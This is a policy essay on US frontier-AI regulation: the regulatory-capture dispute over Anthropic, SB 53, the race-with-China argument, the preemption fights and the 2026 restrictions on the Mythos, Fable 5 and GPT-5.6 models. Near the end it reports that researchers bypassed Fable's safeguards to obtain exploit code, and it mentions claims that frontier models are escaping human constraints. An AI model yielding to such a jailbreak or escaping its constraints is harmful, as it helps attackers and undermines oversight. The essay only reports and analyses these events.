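A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This is a good reply as far as start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are concerned, but Anthropic may have a reason to harm start-ups that train competing models.

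Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" for trying to deploy AI safely. Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman's venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic. Hoffman defended the company's character, which does little to answer a claim about who profits from a law. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk, who had supported the much stricter SB 1047, agreed with Sacks in one word. Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

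### The case against Anthropic

Sacks's post contained no argument, but his allies had already made most of the following one. Anthropic's leaders warn that AI is dangerous, which makes legislators more willing to regulate models before they have caused harm. The company also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, so it bears some responsibility for every state law the ban would have stopped, including laws it never supported. Each law imposes fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot.

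Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, develop this argument for Andreessen Horowitz. They count more than 1,000 AI bills in the states' 2025 sessions. In 2023, they explain, the Supreme Court let California restrict sales of pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could meet California's standard everywhere, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. An open-weight developer cannot keep its model out of one state, because a business there can download it anyway. A small company in Texas might therefore have to follow New York's rules without having a customer there.

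The investor Lonsdale, in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, goes further, saying that the largest technology companies are "thrilled" by a patchwork of laws that only they can afford to follow. Exemptions for smaller companies may also be temporary. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that these companies' models may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass more laws. Start-ups exempt today could be covered later, when Anthropic has years of experience with the rules.

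Anthropic has since recruited Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the expert group behind SB 53, as its chief global affairs officer. This would be a serious concern if he had expected the job when he worked on the group's report, but his later move does not show that he did. The group's other leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

### Which companies the laws reach

A start-up that builds an application on Claude or another company's model has no duties under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. This remains true if it fine-tunes that model, unless the start-up itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules also do not apply to companies that train smaller models. Perault and Ramaswamy's Texan company would normally be outside both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, wherever people used its model.

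Amodei overstated the exemption. He wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue, but a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has some duties. It must publish a short report with each model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, although an employee can sue a smaller one for retaliation.

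The number of start-ups with these lighter duties depends on the price of computing. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If the price per operation halves, the total falls to $70 million. SB 53 has no cost condition like SB 1047's, so more start-ups will cross its threshold over time. They will have only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million, and a company that can spend $70 million on one training run can afford to meet requirements such as listing the languages its model supports.

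The exemption may even be too generous. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars without selling a product. If it built the most powerful model in the world, it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk until its revenue was high enough.

### What compliance costs

There is no good public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. That supports the general point that fixed costs burden small companies more, but SB 53's main duties, unlike the privacy law, don't apply to small companies.

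The earlier hypothetical example, which assumed a cost of $5 million a year, is a more useful guide because it included the same $500 million exemption. Anthropic's sales in October 2025 were running at $7 billion a year, so that cost would have been 0.07% of its revenue. The maximum penalty of $1 million was equal to about 75 minutes of sales. These sums are too small to hurt Anthropic or to give it much of an advantage over Google or OpenAI.

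The patchwork argument is stronger against other state laws. Two of Perault and Ramaswamy's three main examples, a California proposal and a Colorado law, concern discrimination by automated systems. Legislators did not need to believe in imminent superintelligence to write either. The third is New York's RAISE Act, which the state later changed to match California's safety law. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The largest developers will then have to track different deadlines and forms in three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

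Anthropic is connected to the state laws that do burden start-ups because it opposed the ban on state laws. But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the ban would almost certainly have failed without Anthropic's opposition. Clark's essay cannot have caused SB 53, because Newsom signed the law two weeks before Clark published the essay.

### Why one company might want what its equals resist

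OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is strong evidence that the bill did not favour established AI companies as a group. They had an obvious reason to oppose it, since it put costs and potential liability on large developers and spared almost all their smaller competitors. Google would also have had duties as a cloud provider. The opposition also contradicts Lonsdale's claim that such companies welcome state regulation, since OpenAI specifically asked for federal rules instead.

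But Anthropic could still have gained from a rule that other large companies resisted. Weyerhaeuser profited from the owl rules because they restricted other loggers more. Anthropic had published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, before its main rivals, and it markets itself partly on safety. A law requiring every large developer to have such a policy would require little more of Anthropic. It could also stop a less careful competitor from releasing a model sooner and would make it harder for rivals to abandon their safety promises when business was difficult.

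For SB 53 this advantage is small, because the other leading developers had also published safety policies by 2025. SB 1047 offered a much larger one, because its early drafts gave the state more power to intervene before any harm occurred, and delaying a rival's model by a few months could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic asked Wiener to remove much of that power. A company trying to obstruct its competitors would have wanted to keep it in the bill, unless the company feared that the state would use the power against it too.

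A company that sincerely feared a race to release unsafe models would also want its competitors bound by the rules it already followed. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore cannot show whether it acted from conviction or for profit. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires harm to the public, and Sacks did not identify any start-up that SB 53 had harmed. People who think the public needed SB 1047 can make a better case for capture, but mainly against the companies that fought the bill. Their case against Anthropic would rest on the amendments that weakened the bill.

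## The race with China as a reason for fewer rules

David Sacks objected to state AI laws because he thought they hurt start-ups. Since 2024, people in Washington have also opposed such laws because of China. Their argument, in full, is:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. China is trying to build it and could get there first.
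4. Rules on American developers would cost them enough time to change the outcome.
5. Therefore, the United States should avoid such rules and stop its states from adopting them.

Few people have made the whole argument. A former OpenAI researcher argued for the first three claims, and OpenAI added the fourth. The White House then adopted much of the conclusion but said little about superintelligence.

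### Aschenbrenner's decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

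Aschenbrenner's main historical example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thought the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks in the 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought superintelligence would speed up research so much that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, or even a few months if AI improved itself quickly enough. He also expected the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

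China was behind, but Aschenbrenner saw two ways for it to catch up. It could build faster than the United States, since in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms from American labs, whose security he thought was so poor that Chinese spies could do so easily. He attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms.

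Aschenbrenner did not ask for general deregulation. He wanted the labs to protect their secrets, build their data centres in the United States and work with the military. He also wanted a large lead, partly so that developers could use some of it up, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems. They could do this with a two-year lead, but would have to rush if the lead were only two months.

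He also had a financial interest. Lawfare, which published a reply on the obstacles to AGI by 2027, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence.

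The commissioners wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Large companies would have gained most. A start-up outside the programme might have waited longer for its chips, which would have made it harder to enter the market even without any safety rule. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

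The recommendation gave no date for AGI and did not describe a similar Chinese programme. It asked for public support and did not mention lighter regulation, but the two were soon linked. That February, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a bipartisan desire to outcompete China and a government with little intention of regulating AI.

Congress did not create the proposed programme to build AGI before China. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

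### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI (2025) combined a forecast of AGI with a request for fewer rules in the proposals for a national AI Action Plan that it sent to the White House on 13 March. It began by saying that America's AI industry was approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030", and wrote that DeepSeek's recent model showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

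OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government in exchange for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Participants would get protection from liability, including "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a regulation was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. The figure of 781 overstates the burden states were likely to impose, because it counted bills on every AI subject and states enact only a small share of the bills they consider.

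OpenAI wanted the government to defend "fair use", the American copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. It argued that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses". At the time, OpenAI was facing copyright suits, including one from the New York Times. Its conclusion is too strong, because a developer that has to pay for books and articles can still train on them. Reaching agreements with millions of authors would be slow and expensive, but that is at least as good a reason to create a simpler way to pay them as it is to pay them nothing.

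OpenAI also favoured tax credits, loans and government purchase commitments for data centres. For allied countries, it suggested security conditions that could include banning Huawei's chips and Chinese models that endanger privacy or security. Such a ban might be justified, but OpenAI suggested it in the same submission in which it sought lighter rules for itself, and the ban would have kept a cheap competitor out of data centres across much of the world.

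Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary published later that month, called preemption "fundamentally a debate about national security, economic dominance, and federalism". That list did not include consumer protection, the subject of many of the bills.

### Vance's speech and the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He did not base this argument on superintelligence. According to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he said of AI, "It will never replace human beings", and criticised industry leaders for talking about fears that it would replace workers.

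Vance instead used the regulatory capture argument. In the recording on Dailymotion, he says that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation often already have a market advantage. He thought leaders should ask whom the rules would benefit when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules. That question is sensible, but it applies equally when such a company asks for relief from rules, as OpenAI did a month later in a letter that quoted Vance approvingly.

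The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, described a race for "global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and so gain economic and military power. Neither the introduction nor the passage on regulation mentioned AGI or superintelligence, and a person could accept all these claims while expecting AI to remain a tool indefinitely.

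Under Trump's AI Action Plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would look for state laws that interfered with its work. The federal government was not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but the plan did not define "prudent". StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) connected the funding threat with a proposed ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

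OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. The White House could threaten to withhold money, but only Congress could provide the preemption OpenAI had requested. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, partly because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed developer such as OpenAI. It gave some attention to safety as well, calling for more research into controlling AI systems.

### The 10,068 comments

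OpenAI's letter was one of 10,068 responses to the White House's request for ideas. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to classify all the responses and also read 45 closely. They discarded 485 as vague, unserious or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, a group they called civil society.

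Industry generally wanted federal preemption and light regulation. Large companies wanted one set of rules for the whole country, while venture capital firms said they wanted to spare start-ups the cost of complying with fifty different sets. Andreessen Horowitz opposed burdens based on "speculative fear". Many civil society groups welcomed state laws. Just Security found much the same agreement on preemption, energy and export controls in its overview of the submissions.

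The Harvard researchers found little advocacy for safety among the companies, with Anthropic the main exception. Anthropic also cited the race with China, but to argue for stricter measures. It wanted tighter export controls, government testing of powerful models and better security at the labs, because the theft of one frontier model could undo the advantage the chip controls were meant to protect.

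These results are more reliable for the 45 submissions than for the full set. To choose a method, the researchers compared the labels of two language models, which agreed on about 85% of the worldviews, but both models could be wrong where they agreed. In their instructions, the researchers listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of "accelerationists", who want faster development, but told the model to classify talk of a global AI race under "national security hawks". The totals therefore cannot show how often people used the race as an argument for deregulation. None of the six categories recorded whether a commenter thought AGI was near.

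The comments also do not offer a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, as the paper says. People chose whether to write, and one of the discarded comments called AI a "huckster scam", which is arguably a policy view. IFP, a think tank that built a database of the responses, attributed about 93% to individuals, most of whom wrote very little. IAPP's *AI in every home* counted about 755 from organisations. The sample is still useful for studying the companies, because they stated in their own submissions what they wanted.

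A later paper, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), observed that presenting AI as a winner-takes-all race can make caution look unpatriotic. Leach had reached a similar conclusion about the Senate hearings.

### Does the argument hold?

The claim that superintelligence is near looks more plausible than it did when Aschenbrenner made it in 2024, given AI's later results in mathematics and the growing share of AI research that AI does itself. Anyone who rejected his argument then only because the timeline seemed absurd has reason to reconsider.

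It is harder to show that the first country to build superintelligence would keep its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Aschenbrenner replies that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could design a better successor. But the leader would still need factories, energy and time for physical tests, and he admitted that such constraints could slow progress. Nobody has been able to test his claim that a short lead would be decisive, though he may be right.

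Aschenbrenner's fear of theft also weakens the case for speed. If Chinese spies can copy a finished model, a two-year lead in research lasts only until they do, and an American company that moves faster gives them a better model to steal. A law that made developers protect their models would then do more to preserve the lead than an exemption from paperwork. SB 1047 contained such a requirement, so opponents who cited the race with China to reject the whole bill were also rejecting the protection that Aschenbrenner thought most urgent.

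Rules differ greatly in how much they delay AI development. A six-month wait for a licence could use up most of a narrow lead, but SB 53 lets developers release a model without waiting for approval. A law on hiring software or children's chatbots would hardly affect the training of a frontier model. The argument is strongest when applied to building permits. OpenAI told the White House that new power lines could take ten years or more, a much longer delay than any safety law in California or New York has imposed.

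China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register many public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment before launch. These rules mostly concern political content and do not cover purely internal research, so they are not a model for American safety law. But they were in force when DeepSeek produced the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

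Even if every claim about the race is true, it does not justify rejecting every rule. Americans would also lose if their own developers built a superintelligence they could not control. Aschenbrenner thought this danger serious enough to justify spending months of the lead on safety. Lawmakers who accept his view of the race still have to decide how much of the lead, if any, to spend this way.

### Is China running the same race?

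Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, so he was predicting a race more than describing one. The 2030 date in OpenAI's letter matches the Chinese government's 2017 target for making China the world's leading centre for AI innovation. China could achieve that broad industrial goal without building AGI.

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly aimed to get factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. On this evidence, China's leaders cared more about spreading existing technology through the economy than about being first to superintelligence. If so, the United States could slow frontier development somewhat without letting China reach superintelligence first, because China was not racing to build it.

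Chinese companies complicate this view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's eventual aim was artificial superintelligence. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had called for attention to general AI as early as April 2023. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. A company can catch up without a national programme, and the government could take over its work later.

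In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

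The essay is evidence that fear of losing control has reached the party's official press, so American lawmakers can no longer assume that only Western campaigners worry about it. It is weaker evidence that China would slow down, because a journal article doesn't bind the government, and China, being behind, would benefit if such warnings persuaded the United States to wait. Aschenbrenner had also expected governments alarmed by superintelligence to race harder, because each would fear losing to the other. To find out whether China would accept limits, American officials would have to propose some and see whether both sides could verify them.

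### Preemption and the 99–1 vote

In Congress, the race argument mainly supported preemption of state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funds.

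Much of the opposition was about harms people already knew about. The letters that Democrats entered into the record of a House hearing on 21 May included ones from the National Association of Attorneys General and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, while the Republicans' included ones from the technology lobby TechNet and groups representing landlords (U.S. Congress, 2025). State AI laws also affect cars and rents, which explains why people with no opinion about superintelligence took part in the debate.

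Those who did bring up rapidly advancing AI mostly opposed the ban. In a New York Times article that June, Amodei wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that a ten-year ban was therefore far too blunt. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her point holds on almost any timeline, and the faster someone expects AI to improve, the less sense it makes to bar states from responding for a decade when Congress has no rules of its own.

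Child safety did more to decide the outcome. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. Child-safety advocates said the exceptions were too weak, and Blackburn withdrew her support. She argued that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

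The vote margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who voted that way would have supported another version. Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) noted that the White House returned to the subject of state laws soon after the budget became law.

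Republican leaders tried again that autumn, by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. Trump again cited a race with foreign adversaries, but the order's main example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with superintelligence. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules alone, evidently because of the July vote. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so companies still had to obey them.

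In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for that law, which combined preemption with protections for children. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites reporting that officials also urged Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills requiring safety and transparency measures from AI companies. That spring a new Anthropic model alarmed the administration, which began to consider reviewing models before release. The columnist, Casey Newton, thought this made a ban on state laws even less likely to pass.

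Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act both stood. But a draft federal law that Anthropic was circulating in October would also have overridden some state laws, so the dispute was now partly about what Congress should replace them with, not just whether to preempt them.

### Money for the 2026 elections

Both sides of the preemption fight spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 to support candidates who favoured a single, light national framework. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its Federal Election Commission filing at the end of that month showed that its largest funders were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale,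 who had accused the largest companies of welcoming a patchwork of state laws, also backed it.

Anthropic has funded the other side of the debate, announcing a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. The group supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards and oppose preemption without strong federal rules. By September, press reports put Anthropic's total at $40 million. Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so the first gift is public because Anthropic chose to announce it.

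The two totals cover different periods, but Leading the Future clearly had more money. Its backers also had more in common with the critics of regulatory capture than with the companies those critics usually accuse. A critic who thinks Anthropic's gifts were an attempt to buy favourable rules should suspect the same of investors who paid to prevent rules. Brockman's donation is harder to classify because he gave it personally but helped run OpenAI, which had asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and for preemption in 2025.

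The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By late February 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against him ahead of the June Democratic primary, and a super PAC linked to Public First Action had committed $450,000 to support him. In its best-known attacks, the group barely mentioned AI. It criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to the federal immigration agency, although Lonsdale had co-founded the company.

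Leading the Future evidently thought immigration would persuade Manhattan Democrats more than an argument about China would. The campaign could still influence AI policy, because legislators considering a safety bill in other states could see how much a sponsor might have to spend to defend a seat.

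## US government restrictions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed rules on AI developers because of the race with China, restricted the newest models of two American companies, first Anthropic and then OpenAI. Officials feared that the models would help hackers and said almost nothing about superintelligence.

### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine just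 by connecting to it.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to use it to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called Anthropic's announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. The announcement was good publicity, but outsiders could check some of its claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026), an Associated Press report. The institute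 said only that Mythos could break into systems with weak security, which was a narrower finding than Anthropic's.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). Ten days later, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met Amodei. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans.

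Platformer reported that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that future models might reach the public only "after they’ve been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The FDA approves medicines, so Hassett was describing a licence. Wiles wrote soon afterwards that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (The Daily Signal, 2026) took this as a sign that a licence was unlikely.

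### The executive order of 2 June

On 21 May, Trump postponed signing an AI executive order because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead. On 2 June, he signed a text that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as nearly identical.

Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models are covered. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose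 those partners together with the government. Because this access comes before the first outside partners get the model, the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days. Much of the press instead described it as 30 days before public release.

The order imposes no duty on developers. It does not mention superintelligence, AGI or loss of control, and hacking is the only ability it tells agencies to test. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* nevertheless describes it as more far-reaching than Biden's 2023 order, which did not encourage companies to hand over the models themselves before selling them.

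David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). The clause he meant says only that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

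### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

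Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that a report by Amazon researchers had triggered the directive. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the restriction only denied hackers help they could get elsewhere.

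The legal basis was thin. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence rule covers only certain countries, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

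It also gives reasons to doubt that using Fable counts as an export. Users receive answers but not the model's weights, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt machine-readable software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Copying a model through its answers is similarly laborious, so the exemption weakens that reply.

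Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the consultation process in the statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

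On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both versions. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

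### The request to OpenAI

Before the first restriction ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

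OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". After the Commerce Department did more testing, the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

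| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Letter from the commerce secretary | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export control law | None cited |
| Reported concern | A way around Fable's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Who could use the model | Nobody at first, then listed organisations | A small group of customers known to the government |
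| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| End | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | General release on 9 July |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |

Administration officials gave conflicting accounts of what the government had done. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A week later, a White House official disputed reports that OpenAI had received approval, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." This appears to be legally correct for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline, so it had reason to think that refusing could have consequences.

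Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". The free-market Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. An informal licence can be worse than a formal one for developers, because they cannot tell in advance how to qualify and have nowhere to appeal.

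### What changed officials' minds

Officials had dismissed fears about AI safety in 2025, as Vance did in Paris, but their statements in 2026 point clearly to hacking as the reason for the change. Hassett tied his drug-style approval plan to models that could create "vulnerabilities", and said Bessent and Powell had gone through "the cyber risks" at the bank meeting. In April, Vance told company heads that new models could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to people familiar with the call cited in the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

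Sacks's reaction is the most informative because he had accused Anthropic of frightening people for profit. Forecasts of superintelligence had not persuaded him, but a demonstrated ability did. He said one always had to ask whether Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, but that this one was "more on the real side", since a model that is better at programming will also be better at finding bugs. He still disagreed with people who were "treating this like some existential threat".

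Forecasts of how soon competitors would match Mythos did matter. Jack Clark predicted in April that other companies would have systems similar to Mythos in a few months and that open-weight Chinese models would follow within 18 months. Sacks expected Chinese models with advanced hacking abilities within six months and concluded that the government should strengthen American systems rather than constrain American companies (Tech Policy Press). Clark's prediction about other companies came true when OpenAI finished GPT-5.6, less than three months after Mythos.

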